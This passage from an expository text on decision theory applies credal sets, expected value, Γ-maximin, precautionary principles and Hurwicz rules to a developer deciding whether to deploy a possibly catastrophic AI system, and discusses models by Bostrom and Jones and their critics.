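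The complaint is weaker than it seems, because the sign can be indeterminate even when the range is not centred on break-even. In the running example, the range is 0.02 to 0.30. Proceeding is worth −6 at the midpoint of 0.16, but its value is positive for every p below 0.10. To settle the sign, the upper end would have to fall to a third of its value, or the lower end rise to five times its value. A range that only just crosses break-even should arouse suspicion. If the developer's range were 0.02 to 0.11, a small and defensible change to the upper end would settle the sign, and an outsider could fairly ask why the developer had not made it. A developer that claims the sign is indeterminate ought to report, along with its range, how far either end would have to move to settle it.

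### Why expert disagreement is not a credal set

A range that runs from the lowest expert estimate to the highest can be so wide that it is hardly better than total ignorance. For AI, it would run from effectively zero to 99 per cent. One person with an eccentric opinion could also widen the range at any time.

A credal set represents the developer's own evidence, whereas a list of experts' estimates contains the opinions of people who have seen different evidence, some of whom may have reasoned badly. The developer may know something that rules out an estimate on the list, and the set should include possibilities that every expert has overlooked. The list also depends on which experts the developer consults. A developer that consulted only the Harvard audience would have started from about 50 per cent, and one that consulted only the sceptical forecasters from about 0.1 per cent.

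Ellsberg was right to treat disagreement among experts as a sign of ambiguity. When a well-informed person gives an extreme estimate of the probability of net benefit, the developer should ask why. If the developer finds a mistake in the reasoning, or finds that the person was answering a different question, it can leave the estimate out of its range. If it looks carefully and finds nothing wrong, it has a reason to keep the estimate in.

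A defender of precise credences may prefer to average the estimates. This can work well when many people judge the same thing and their errors are unrelated, but for AI the method of averaging can determine the answer. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent on the same question. In the running example, the median makes proceeding worth +5 and the mean makes it worth −6.2. The same problem arises with the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. Weighting the concerned experts' 20 per cent and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent equally gives 10.06 per cent, which makes proceeding worth −0.06. Giving the sceptics 51 per cent of the weight lowers the average to about 9.86 per cent and makes proceeding worth about +0.14. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) is about 1.5 per cent, which makes proceeding worth about +8.5.

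Anyone who averages the forecasts has to assume that everyone was answering the same question, that the sample is balanced, and that there are grounds for choosing how much weight each group gets. Superforecasters have better records on short-term questions, while the experts know more about AI, and no record shows which matters more for events decades away. The developer may still have to pick a weight to calculate anything. If shifting that weight by one percentage point reverses the decision, the developer cannot rely on the average to decide whether to proceed.

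## Deciding by expected value

A developer that has settled on one probability can always reach an answer with the expected-value rule, by choosing the option with the higher expected value, or either option if they are equal. A benefit lost by holding back counts as much as an equal harm caused by going ahead, so the rule doesn't favor Hold for being cautious. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will probably think this is right, since people who die for lack of a cure are no better off than people who die in an accident.

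### What Savage's theorem supports

Decision theorists often defend the rule with representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions already chooses as the rule requires. Savage's theorem, the best known, starts with only a person's preferences between options and derives their probabilities from their bets. Suppose that, for the same prize, you would rather bet on a rocket launch failing than on four tosses of a fair coin all landing heads, but would rather bet on three heads in three tosses than on the launch failing. You are then acting as if the chance of failure is between 1/16 and 1/8. Bets on longer sequences of tosses narrow this range until only one number fits. Once your probabilities are fixed, your choices between gambles with different prizes show how much you value each prize. Savage proved that if your preferences obey his axioms, there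 is exactly one probability function, and one scale of value (apart from the choice of zero and unit), on which you always prefer the option with the higher expected value.

The theorem doesn't determine which probability a developer should have. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 and another who puts it at 0.30 can both obey every axiom. The axioms also include completeness, which requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. A developer with a range of probabilities denies that it prefers either Proceed or Hold, or that it is indifferent between them, so an argument that assumes completeness is unlikely to persuade it. A defender of the rule can answer that the developer has to do something and that its choice will reveal a preference, but people who are forced to choose can take an option without preferring it.

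People's bets on human extinction can't reveal how likely they think it is. Savage assumed that a prize is worth the same to you whatever else happens, but a prize that pays out only if everyone is dead is worth nothing to anyone.

The scale of value in Savage's theorem already includes the person's attitude to risk. So a developer can't use the theorem to justify putting money or years of life directly into the formula, unless it thinks a gain of 20 is twice as good as a gain of 10.

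### Picking one number from the range

In the running example, Proceed is worth 10 − 100p and Stage is worth 4 − 24p. They are equal when 76p = 6, so Proceed is best when p is below about 0.079. Stage is best from there to about 0.167, Hold is best above that, and Scale back is never best.

There are several respectable ways to reduce the developer's range of 0.02 to 0.30 to a single p.

| Summary of the range | p | Best option | Next best |
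|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.160 | Stage (+0.16) | Hold (0) |
| Geometric mean of the two chances of catastrophe | 0.077 | Proceed (+2.25) | Stage (+2.14) |
| Geometric mean of the two odds of catastrophe | 0.086 | Stage (+1.95) | Proceed (+1.45) |
| Geometric mean of the two chances of success | 0.172 | Hold (0) | Stage (−0.12) |

How the developer summarizes the probabilities determines the decision. Even the same kind of average can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether the developer averages the chances of catastrophe or the chances of success.

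The midpoint is perhaps the easiest choice to justify, because it comes from giving every value of p in the range equal weight. But weighting the probabilities equally means weighting the odds unequally, and the principle of indifference gives no reason to prefer equal weights on one over the other, just as it gave no single way to divide up the colours of a book. A defender of precise credences would tell the developer to set formulas aside and think harder about p, but choosing between Proceed and Stage might require the developer to distinguish 0.077 from 0.086.

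The choice between Proceed and Stage can also matter a lot even when the margin in the table is narrow. Proceed beats Stage by only 0.11 units at p = 0.077, but it is about 4.5 units better at p = 0.02 and 16.8 units worse at p = 0.30. The developer loses this information when it replaces the range of p with one number.

### How much risk a longer life would justify

The running example uses invented payoffs. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about extinction, uses years of life instead in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Holding back isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

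Bostrom supposes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

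The break-even formula from the previous section, G/(G + L), explains why the limit is so high. The gain from success is 1,360 years and the loss from catastrophe is 40, so break-even is 1,360/1,400. The gain here is 34 times the loss, whereas in the running example it is one ninth of the loss.

The limit therefore depends on how much longer and better life would become. Let m₀ and q₀ be the annual risk of death and the quality of a year of life before a successful launch, and let m₁ and q₁ be their values afterwards. Launching is better than never launching if x is below 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀). If life expectancy rises only to 60 years, the limit falls to a third. It falls further if people care less about years in the distant future. The rows with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year apply Bostrom's discounting formula to the same choice.

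| Life expectancy after AI | Quality of life after AI | Discount rate | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | unchanged | none | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years | doubled | 3% | 72.1% |
| 60 years | doubled | none | 66.7% |
| 1,400 years | unchanged | 3% | 44.2% |
| 60 years | unchanged | none | 33.3% |
| 60 years | unchanged | 3% | 15.2% |

For a developer whose range is 0.02 to 0.30, launching is better than never launching at every probability in the range, except with the values in the last row. With those values, launching is better at some probabilities and worse at others, so the sign is indeterminate. A developer can therefore go from an indeterminate sign to a positive one by being more optimistic about medicine, without learning anything about the risk.

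### When to launch

Launching now and never launching are not the only options, because safety research may reduce the risk while people wait. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate r. If the launch happens after t years, expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

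If the current risk is p, waiting another year lowers it by about r × p. But about 2.5 per cent of people die in that year, and each loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and waiting is no longer worthwhile. The table shows this threshold for four rates of progress, along with the optimal delays given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

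| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting is pointless when progress is slow and brief when it is fast. Oddly, at the slowest rate in the table, the model justifies launching at once despite a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. This is because it includes only deaths that occur before the launch or are caused by it.

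Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent raises the delay from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. Doubling the quality of life after AI reduces it to zero. Bostrom also allows for the possibility that people value an eleventh extra century less than a first extra decade. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, and he models this reluctance using estimates from health economics. Accounting for it lengthens most of the delays slightly. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, launching at the best moment still carries about a one in five chance that everyone dies.

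In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that the risk falls fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. The risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for the following five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. If the system is available today, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent or more. He advises developing the system quickly and then taking more time before deploying it fully.

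All these pauses end exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so they mostly reflect the schedule that Bostrom chose. We can't tell whether that schedule is realistic, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A developer that is unsure about p₀ should be at least as unsure about r. Even if r were known, the best delay would still depend on p₀. With progress of 10 per cent a year and no discounting, the best delay is zero if p₀ is 0.02 and about four and a half years if p₀ is 0.30.

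### Growth, extinction and the value of being richer

The economist Charles Jones applies the same rule to a different benefit and usually gets much more cautious results. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises consumption per person by 10 per cent a year while people use it, but that each year of use has a probability δ of ending humanity. He then asks how many years people should run the AI before stopping, given that they keep the gains for good.

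Based on how economists value reductions in people's risk of death, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If δ is 1 per cent, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption and raises consumption by 10 per cent, so it is worth having. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more, and they should stop when it is worth ten years of consumption. If δ is 2 per cent, even the first year costs the equivalent of 12 per cent, so they should not start.

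How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with γ. If γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. With δ at 1 per cent, people should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ = 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If γ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, when the total risk has reached about 2 per cent.

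The acceptable risk is so low for γ = 2 and γ = 3 because well-being then has a ceiling. On Jones's figures for γ = 2, a year at today's average American consumption is worth 6 and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7, so even infinite wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven (about 0.14). For γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the largest acceptable risk is one in thirteen (about 0.08). Both limits fall within the developer's range of 0.02 to 0.30, so the expected value of a gamble on unlimited wealth could be positive or negative.

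The two models differ mainly in what AI would provide, which is extra years of life in Bostrom's and, in the simplest version of Jones's, extra goods for people who may already have plenty. When Jones lets AI reduce mortality as well, his results move towards Bostrom's. Even with γ = 3, a risk of about 25 per cent can be worth taking to halve death rates, because a person who cares only about staying alive doesn't mind whether the danger is cancer or AI. A developer that relies on expected value to justify a large risk therefore needs evidence that its technology will make people live much longer, since faster growth is not enough unless γ is close to 1.

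Jones also finds that poor people, for whom extra consumption is worth more, should accept larger risks than rich people. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about the old and the sick, who can't wait long for a safer launch. The best launch date may differ even among people who agree about all the probabilities.

Expected-value reasoning can also support spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on making AI safer, even if future generations are given no weight.

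### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. Philosophers call this a person-affecting perspective, as opposed to an impersonal one, which also counts the people who might exist later. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the restriction startling in a writer who made his name by stressing the value of the far future. He also complains that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. (In the surgery analogy the patient would normally sign a form.)

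One reader made a different objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The inequality that allows a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone therefore also allows killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this horrifying, and the reader argues that the gamble with extinction is, if anything, worse, because the surviving 3 per cent could at least have descendants.

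Bostrom replied that the inequality states only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat rounding people up and killing them differently from letting technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These points are reasonable but don't help a developer much, because a company that launches a system it believes may kill everyone is doing more than letting technology advance. And if it matters how people come to die, or how evenly the deaths are spread, expected years of life leave out something important.

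Bostrom's more general answer is that the model is one of several ways to look at the question. He claims only that the person-affecting perspective may belong in a more complicated view, like one party in a "moral parliament", not that it is correct. According to the paper, its analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. Häggström calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", and thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this half of the analysis and postponing the other.

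Working out what one moral view implies is ordinary philosophical practice, and Bostrom's earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view. But a developer can't act on what one view recommends without knowing how much weight to give that view, and Bostrom doesn't say. His readers also disagreed about the weight. Bostrom argued that governments behave more as if they cared only about living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever exist. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive has a good life.

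The critic's distinction matters a great deal to the result. Suppose that, unless AI destroys it, humanity will continue for another F years at its present size, and that a year of a future person's life counts as much as a year of ours. For each person now alive, success is then worth 1,400 + F years and never launching is worth 40 + F. Launching is better if x is below

1,360/(1,400 + F).

If F is zero, the limit is the familiar 97 per cent. If F is 12,200 years, the limit is 10 per cent, the same as the break-even probability in the running example. For a developer whose range is 0.02 to 0.30, launching beats never launching on every probability if F is less than about 3,100 years, and loses on every probability if F is more than about 66,600. In between, the result depends on which probability in the range is used. The calculation leaves out other threats to humanity that AI might prevent,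 and including them would raise the limit. But it shows that anyone who gives future people substantial weight can't rely much on the 97 per cent figure.

A milder test doesn't require an estimate of how long humanity will last. Another reader of Bostrom's paper asked how long a launch could wait if people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch on Bostrom's formula is after about nine years, when the risk is 32 per cent and life expectancy is 774 years. Giving up a tenth of those years extends the wait to about 22 years, by which time the risk is about 16 per cent. This fairly small sacrifice halves the risk because life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum while the risk keeps falling.

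Other readers pointed to outcomes that Bostrom's main results omit. AI might leave people alive in conditions worse than death, which would lower the acceptable risk. Better medicine might also arrive without superintelligence, and then fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom considers the second possibility separately. If death rates fell to their lowest level before the launch, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 per cent would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years in the version of the model with several phases. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main results assume that it won't happen.

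### Values as a range

A developer can be unsure whether to count future generations, or whether γ is 1 or 2, so its values may form a range just as its probabilities do.

Suppose proceeding would still bring a gain of 10 if it went well, but the developer thinks a catastrophe could reasonably count as a loss of 40 to 400. If the probability of catastrophe, p, is fixed at 0.05, the expected value of proceeding is 9.5 − 0.05L, where L is the loss. This is +7.5 if L is 40 and −10.5 if L is 400, so the sign is indeterminate even though the probability is precise. If p can also range from 0.02 to 0.30, the expected value runs from +9 to −113.

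Someone committed to maximising expected value can average over values as well as probabilities. If losses of 40 and 400 get equal weight, the average loss is 220 and proceeding is worth −1.5. If the smaller loss gets 60 per cent of the weight, the average is 184 and proceeding is worth +0.3. The developer again has to justify weights that decide the answer, but no forecasting record could help justify these.

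It also needs a common unit, which is harder to find for values than for probabilities. The view that only living people count and the view that everyone who will ever live counts can both be expressed in years of life, as in the calculation with F. But on that scale far more is at stake on the second view, so it will dominate the average even if the developer gives it little weight. The developer could rescale the two views so that the best and worst outcomes are equally far apart on each, which would greatly reduce the influence of future generations on the average. Savage's theorem can't be used to choose the scale, because it applies to someone whose preferences already determine how much each outcome matters.

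## Deciding by the worst expected value (Γ-maximin)

A developer who can't justify any particular weights for the probabilities in its range can use Γ-maximin, which doesn't require weights. This rule selects the option with the highest lower expected value. (Statisticians traditionally wrote Γ, the Greek capital gamma, for the set of probability functions.) In the running example, the lower expected values are −20 for Proceed, −12 for Scale back, −3.2 for Stage and 0 for Hold, so the rule selects Hold.

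The three negative figures all come from p = 0.30, the upper end of the range. The lower end, p = 0.02, does not affect them. If new evidence extended the range down to zero, or narrowed it to between 0.29 and 0.30, the lower expected values and the decision would stay the same. Only evidence about the upper end could change the decision. The upper end would have to fall below 1/6 before the rule selected Stage, and below about 0.079 before it selected Proceed.

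The developer therefore acts just like someone who maximises expected value with p = 0.30, but only because all three risky options do worst at that probability. In Ellsberg's urn, by contrast, a bet on black does worst if there are no black balls, and a bet on yellow does worst if there are no yellow ones. The minimum expected winnings are higher for bet I (red) than for bet II (black), at $33.33 against $0, and higher for bet IV (black or yellow) than for bet III (red or yellow), at $66.67 against $33.33. Γ-maximin therefore produces the popular pattern of choices, which maximising expected value with a single probability assignment cannot do.

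### Worst outcomes and worst expected values

Maximin, an older rule named after the statistician Abraham Wald, compares options by their worst outcomes and ignores probability. The worst outcomes in the running example are −90, −54, −20 and 0, so Wald's rule also selects Hold, and would do so however unlikely the catastrophe was. Γ-maximin, by contrast, would select Proceed if the evidence limited p to between 0.02 and 0.03, because the worst expected values would then be +7, +4.2, +3.28 and 0.

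Troffaes describes Γ-maximin as the best a player can do in a game against nature, where nature picks the probability function that minimises the player's expected gain. Nature can pick only from the credal set, so it can't set p to 0.9 if the evidence rules out anything above 0.30. If the evidence rules out nothing, nature can make the worst outcome certain, and Γ-maximin coincides with maximin.

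### Why someone might reason this way

Savage derived expected-value maximisation from axioms about preference. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) did the same for maximising the worst expected value. They kept several of the usual axioms: a person can rank any two options, the rankings are transitive and have no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. They added one axiom and weakened another.

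The new axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that when you are indifferent between two options, you like a mixture of them at least as much as either. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You can win $100 by betting on red or by betting on black, and you are indifferent between the two bets. If you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, your chance of winning is 50 per cent whatever the proportions are. The axiom lets you strictly prefer the coin toss, as a hedge against not knowing the proportions.

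The standard independence axiom rules out that strict preference. It requires your ranking of two options to stay the same when you mix each, in the same proportion, with any third option. Mixing the red bet half and half with the black bet gives the coin toss, and mixing the black bet with itself gives the black bet. So if you were indifferent between red and black, independence requires you to be indifferent between the coin toss and the black bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler use a weaker axiom, certainty-independence, which applies only to mixtures with an option that is equally good in every state and so can't hedge anything.

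They prove that a person satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a scale of value and a closed, convex set C of probability functions such that the person always prefers the option whose minimum expected value across C is higher. (A convex set contains every average of its members.) Unless the person is indifferent between all options, there is only one such set.

The main idea of the proof is fairly simple. Let I(f) be the value of a sure thing that the person considers exactly as good as f. Certainty-independence implies that adding a fixed amount to every payoff of f adds the same amount to I(f), and that doubling every payoff doubles it. Uncertainty aversion implies that

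I(f + g) ≥ I(f) + I(g),

because two options held together may hedge each other. If the two sides were always equal, I would be an expected value on one probability function. With the inequality, a standard theorem about separating convex sets shows that I is the lowest of a set of expected values.

Hedging can matter to developers too. Suppose one design brings +10 if a certain theory is true and −8 if it is false, a rival design does the reverse, and the theory's probability, given the evidence, could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Each design has a lower expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6, so Γ-maximin ranks doing nothing above building either. But putting half the budget into each brings +1 whether or not the theory is true, and Γ-maximin ranks that above doing nothing. The running example has no such hedge.

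The theorem has two gaps as an argument for Γ-maximin. First, like Savage's theorem, it assumes that a person can rank any two options, and a developer who cannot rank Proceed against Hold can reject that assumption in both theorems. Second, the set C comes from the person's preferences, not from the evidence. A developer whose evidence allows any p from 0.02 to 0.30 could satisfy every axiom with a C that stopped at 0.10, and would then choose Stage. The developer could also satisfy them with a C that contained only one probability. The claim that C should include every probability the evidence allows therefore needs a further argument.

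### The precautionary principle

Γ-maximin resembles the precautionary principle, a family of rules that many governments invoke in environmental and health policy. Strong versions require protective measures against a serious harm even when nobody has established how likely it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of their appeal to past cases in which people ignored early warnings and significant damage followed. Under Γ-maximin, a developer can't dismiss a danger as unproven, because the danger counts at the highest probability the evidence allows.

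*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes disliking ambiguity from avoiding risk. People who dislike ambiguity act as if the probabilities were unfavourable when they can't assign precise ones, while people who avoid risk pay more attention to bad scenarios even when they know the probabilities. Γ-maximin reflects only the dislike of ambiguity, so a developer that knew the risk was exactly 5 per cent would proceed under the rule, although a risk-avoiding developer might not.

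Some philosophers restrict worst-case reasoning to special conditions. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls thought maximin rational when people have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, care relatively little about doing better than the minimum it guarantees, and could hardly accept the bad outcomes other options might bring. In 2006, Stephen Gardiner built a "core" precautionary principle on these conditions, adding that the threats must be realistic.

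A catastrophe from AI would certainly be unacceptable, and estimates of its probability are unreliable, although a range of 0.02 to 0.30 reflects some knowledge. It is less clear whether people care little about the gains. On Jones's figures with γ = 2, infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is for the average American, so someone already comfortable would lose little by holding back. On Bostrom's figures, each person could lose 1,360 years of life by holding back. Whether Gardiner's principle covers frontier AI therefore depends on the same disagreement about benefits that divided those two models.

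*There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that the principle matches our intuitions about the central cases. It argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that no single decision rule or formula can capture precaution.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more basic objection in *The Paralyzing Principle*. He argues that because there are risks on every side, a principle of universal precaution forbids every possible step, "including no step at all". If the principle forbids releasing a medical AI because it might cause a disaster, it seems to forbid withholding the AI too, because patients might die without it.

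This is a strong objection to a principle that forbids any option that might do serious harm. But Γ-maximin compares the options' lower expected values, so it can always select the least bad option. If Hold had a lower expected value of −5, perhaps because others might build the technology anyway, the rule would select Stage at −3.2. The philosopher Daniel Steel deals with the problem by requiring that a precautionary principle not recommend against the same precaution it supports. The objection still applies to a developer that gives Hold a value of zero without considering what would be lost by holding back.

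In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he lists four conditions that make it attractive. The first is that the worst cases are very bad and fairly likely, and the second is that they are unlikely but so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify eliminating them anyway. These two add little to expected value. The other two are probability distributions in which extreme harms are more likely than moderate ones, and Knightian uncertainty. Even under these last two, he sees a difficulty if removing the danger would be very costly or would mean giving up very large gains, as it would for a developer that expects AI to cure diseases. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) thinks such uncertainty may well apply to AI, and he describes his concluding paragraphs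 as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar base precaution on what contemporary societies wish to avoid, not on a moral rule. This would support a government's use of the precautionary principle better than a company's, since a company doesn't decide on a society's behalf.

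### Whether the rule is too pessimistic

Mogensen objects that rationality "surely does not require such extreme pessimism, even if it may permit it". On this view, a developer may adopt Γ-maximin, but one who proceeds with the technology hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The coin that lands heads with a probability between 28 and 70 per cent shows how much expected value can be lost through the pessimism of Γ-maximin. One bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and another pays 2.35 either way. The first bet's lowest expected value is 2.28, so Γ-maximin selects the sure 2.35, both from this pair and from the full list of bets that Troffaes considers. But the first bet has the higher expected value whenever the probability of heads is above 0.35, which covers five sixths of the range. At worst it falls short by 0.07, and at best it is ahead by 0.35. At every probability in the range, some bet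 on the full list has a higher expected value than the sure payment.

A defender can reply that the developer need not believe the worst probability is the true one. The developer wants a guaranteed minimum expected value whichever probability is true, and the evidence limits how bad the worst case can be. Weatherson (1998), in *On Uncertainty*, rejects the rule for other reasons but concedes that its results are not particularly counterintuitive when someone makes a single choice.

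The reply requires a well-founded upper end to the range, which is often the hardest part to justify. For the developer whose ten earlier generations of technology were harmless, the upper end depended on an arbitrary choice of s, the number of imaginary past cases. Γ-maximin selects Stage if s = 1, but it selects Hold if s = 3, which puts the upper end at about 0.23.

One remedy, which Weirich discusses in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, is Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin's proposal to take the minimum only over probability functions that are reliable enough. The threshold depends on how much risk of error the person will accept. If the developer considered estimates above 0.15 too unreliable to count, Stage's lowest expected value would be +0.4 and the rule would select it. This answers the objection that the rule is extremely pessimistic, but the developer then has to defend the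 threshold.

Γ-maximin may also fail by its own standard. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* considers someone who must choose a decision rule before knowing what decision they will face. The decision will have three options and two possible states, and every combination of whole-number payoffs up to some limit is equally likely. The credal set gives one of the states a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. Always maximising expected value at the midpoint, 0.35, has a higher worst expected value than always using Γ-maximin. This result is less damaging for a developer facing one very large decision with lopsided payoffs, because that decision is unlike one drawn at random from all these combinations.

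### Restricted Conglomerability

Weatherson's own objection relies on a principle he calls Restricted Conglomerability. Under this principle, you must prefer one option to another now if you would have to prefer it both after learning that some claim is true and after learning that the claim is false.

His example is a game show. A car is behind one of three doors, with an equal chance of each. The contestant picks a door, and the host then opens one of the others, which never has the car behind it. If the contestant's first choice was right, the host can open either of the other doors, and she has no idea how he chooses between them. Let q be the probability that he would then open the one he in fact opened. The probability that her first choice was right becomes

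(1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3) = q/(1 + q),

which is anywhere from 0 to 1/2, because q can be anything from 0 to 1. Before the host acts, a bet that pays $1 if her first choice was right is worth 33 cents, so she gladly buys it for 25. Afterwards, whichever door he opens, the bet's lower expected value is zero, and under Γ-maximin she sells it for 20 cents. She has lost 5 cents for certain.

The same thing can happen to a developer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is known to be exactly 0.06, so that Proceed is worth +4 and Stage +2.56. A new test will sort the system into type A or type B, with an equal chance of each, but nobody knows which type is more dangerous. The two risks must average 0.06, so each could be anything from 0 to 0.12. If the result is A, Proceed has a lower expected value of −2 and Stage of +1.12, so Γ-maximin selects Stage. If the result is B, the figures are the same.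 The developer prefers Proceed before the test and knows that it will prefer Stage afterwards, whatever the test shows. (It might even pay not to see the result.)

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* explains this kind of reversal as a switch between two games against a bookie, who stands for nature. If the bookie must fix the probabilities before the test, making type A more dangerous makes type B safer, and Proceed is worth +4 on average whatever the bookie does. If the bookie can wait for the result, they can make either type the dangerous one. A defender of Γ-maximin can therefore say that the developer should decide which game it is in. But nobody sets how dangerous type A is after seeing the test result, so the game with fixed probabilities seems to describe the developer's position better. In that game the developer should plan to proceed and stick to that plan, even though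 Γ-maximin, applied again after the test, selects Stage.

Defenders can also reject the way the developer updates its beliefs. Weatherson grants that Gilboa and Schmeidler did not design their rule for use with ordinary Bayesian updating, which updates each probability function in the set on the evidence, and that he is objecting to the combination. He also admits that he has no argument for Restricted Conglomerability beyond its intuitive appeal, though he doubts that decision theory can get started without something like it. The intuition is hard to resist in the developer's case, because if the developer would make the same change of plan whatever the result, learning the result cannot justify the change.

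### Rules that give the better end some weight

Γ-maximax is the optimistic counterpart of Γ-maximin. It selects the option with the highest upper expected value, which is Proceed at +8. It ignores the upper end of the range of p, as Γ-maximin ignores the lower end, so a developer using it would still proceed if the range ran from 0.02 to 0.99.

The Hurwicz rule is a compromise between Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax. It weights each option's lower expected value by a and its upper expected value by 1 − a, then selects the option with the highest total. The rule is the same as Γ-maximin when a = 1 and Γ-maximax when a = 0. The table gives each option's Hurwicz value and the figures for minimax regret, another compromise.

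| Option | Hurwicz value | Regret at p = 0.02 | Regret at p = 0.30 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 8 − 28a | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Scale back | 4.8 − 16.8a | 3.2 | 12 | 12 |
| Stage | 3.52 − 6.72a | 4.48 | 3.2 | 4.48 |
| Hold | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The Hurwicz rule selects Proceed if a is below about 0.21, Stage from there to about 0.52, and Hold above that. The developer doesn't have to say how likely a catastrophe is, but in this example choosing a has the same effect as choosing a single probability, because each Hurwicz value equals the expected value at p = 0.02 + 0.28a. Setting a = 0.5, for instance, is equivalent to using the midpoint probability of 0.16.

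One way to set a is to measure the developer's attitude to ambiguity in simpler choices. The bet on black in Ellsberg's urn has an expected value somewhere between $0 and $66.67. Someone who would exchange it for a sure $20, but for nothing less, has an a of 0.7. But Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann found that people's attitudes to ambiguity change between gains and losses and between likely and unlikely events, so a weight measured on small bets may not apply to a small chance of disaster. It is also unclear why the developer's attitude should count when other people bear most of the risk. The weight could instead reflect those people's attitudes, but the Dutch participants who chose between the stock market and a lottery differed so much that no single value would suit them all.

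The payoff of −90 already includes the severity of a catastrophe, so severity is not a good reason for a high a. If the evidence made high values of p more plausible than low ones, the developer would have a reason to weight the probabilities and would no longer need a separate attitude to ambiguity. Choosing this weight is therefore mostly a policy decision about how cautious to be. A developer can at least make that decision before it sees which option the weight favours, and keep to it in later decisions.

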